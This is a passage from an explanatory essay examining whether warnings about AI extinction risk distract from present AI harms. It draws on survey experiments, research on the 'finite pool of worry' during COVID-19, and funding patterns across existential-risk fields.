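Critics of AI policy also complain about misplaced attention, arguing that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The essay *Big bang, low bar* disputes this editorial. It also discusses a *Washington Post* article in which critics said people worried about AI were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

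The people who build AI and profit from it lead the calls to focus on existential risk, according to an opinion piece in The Wire Science. It suggests that one reason is that addressing a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from companies than addressing the harm their products already cause. This may explain why some executives like to discuss extinction, but a self-interested person can still be right about a danger. Self-interest is also a less convincing explanation when a warning costs a company money, as when OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities.

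Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the distraction occurs. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

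The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed participants' ratings, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
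| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, only the two increases for existential harm and the February increase for immediate harm were clearly distinguishable from chance. The fall of 0.42, which fits the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

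These results count against the idea that a warning about extinction distracts people from present harms. But participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from following years of news coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The critics also worry about legislators' time and research money, which may be limited even if people's concern is not.

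The experiments do not show whether interest in AI draws concern away from climate change or nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other social issues were, but their article reports results only for the harms and benefits of AI.

### Attention and worry during COVID-19

Research on climate change comes closer to this question. According to Elke Weber's hypothesis of a "finite pool of worry", people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new danger makes them worry less about the old ones. Researchers could test this during COVID-19, because a frightening danger appeared suddenly while the long-term outlook for the climate barely changed.

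Attention to climate change fell sharply as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans shared 80% less material about it on Facebook. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reported that the word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British Twitter posts in the year to February 2020 and 0.064% in the following months.

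British people's worry about climate change hardly changed in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions, participants rated climate change about as serious as before. On the fourth, about the threat to them and their families, the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19.

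*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same difference between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it any less. The researchers therefore suggest that attention is limited but worry may not be.

Other evidence is less consistent. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of Twitter posts from 2019 to 2021. The study found less fear and anger in posts about climate change as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, and presented this as support for Weber's hypothesis. But the tone of posts is an indirect measure of worry, and the most anxious users may have stopped posting about climate change. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes research that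 found a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, and other research that found an increase across several European countries.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek also report an autumn 2023 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. About 52% said that the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% of all respondents were rather or very worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years. The survey has no comparable figure from before the invasion, so worry about the climate may have fallen, but the war had clearly not eliminated it.

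These studies suggest that attention to AI could displace writing about nuclear war even if researchers remained just as worried about nuclear war. In 2020, the number of papers on pandemics jumped while the field's other subjects did not grow, which fits this explanation. But the pandemic also closed universities and disrupted research, so that year is an imperfect guide to what happens when interest in AI grows.

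### When one risk brings resources to another

Attention to one risk necessarily displaces attention to others only if the total is fixed, and interest in one risk can increase the total. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, replies to the distraction argument in this way. For example, if a law required independent tests of new AI systems, the tests could reveal both biased decisions and dangerous abilities, so people with different worries might support it together. Wright (2022), in *What's so funny about nuclear war?*, applies the same reasoning to different hazards. He thinks the world's attention is badly out of proportion to the threats it faces, but also that adding neglected threats to the list could improve the chances of dealing with those already on it.

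This hopeful argument depends on people acting on their concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaign groups, argue that warnings of extinction from AI have not led to sustained public action. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, public warnings about extinction may have had little effect, good or bad, on support for tackling other hazards.

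Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew alongside its AI grants, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund left almost nothing for hazards other than AI and biosecurity.

A larger budget can outweigh the harm from a mistaken priority. In the earlier example, suppose that exaggerating AI's weight tenfold also persuaded donors to double the field's budget from 140 to 280. AI would take all of it and war would still get nothing. But by the true weights, the field would do about 7% more good than it could have done with an accurate view and the original budget. The world would gain only if the extra 140 would have done less good elsewhere. If the donors had taken it from their giving to nuclear work, the exaggeration would have reduced funding for work on war both inside and outside the field.
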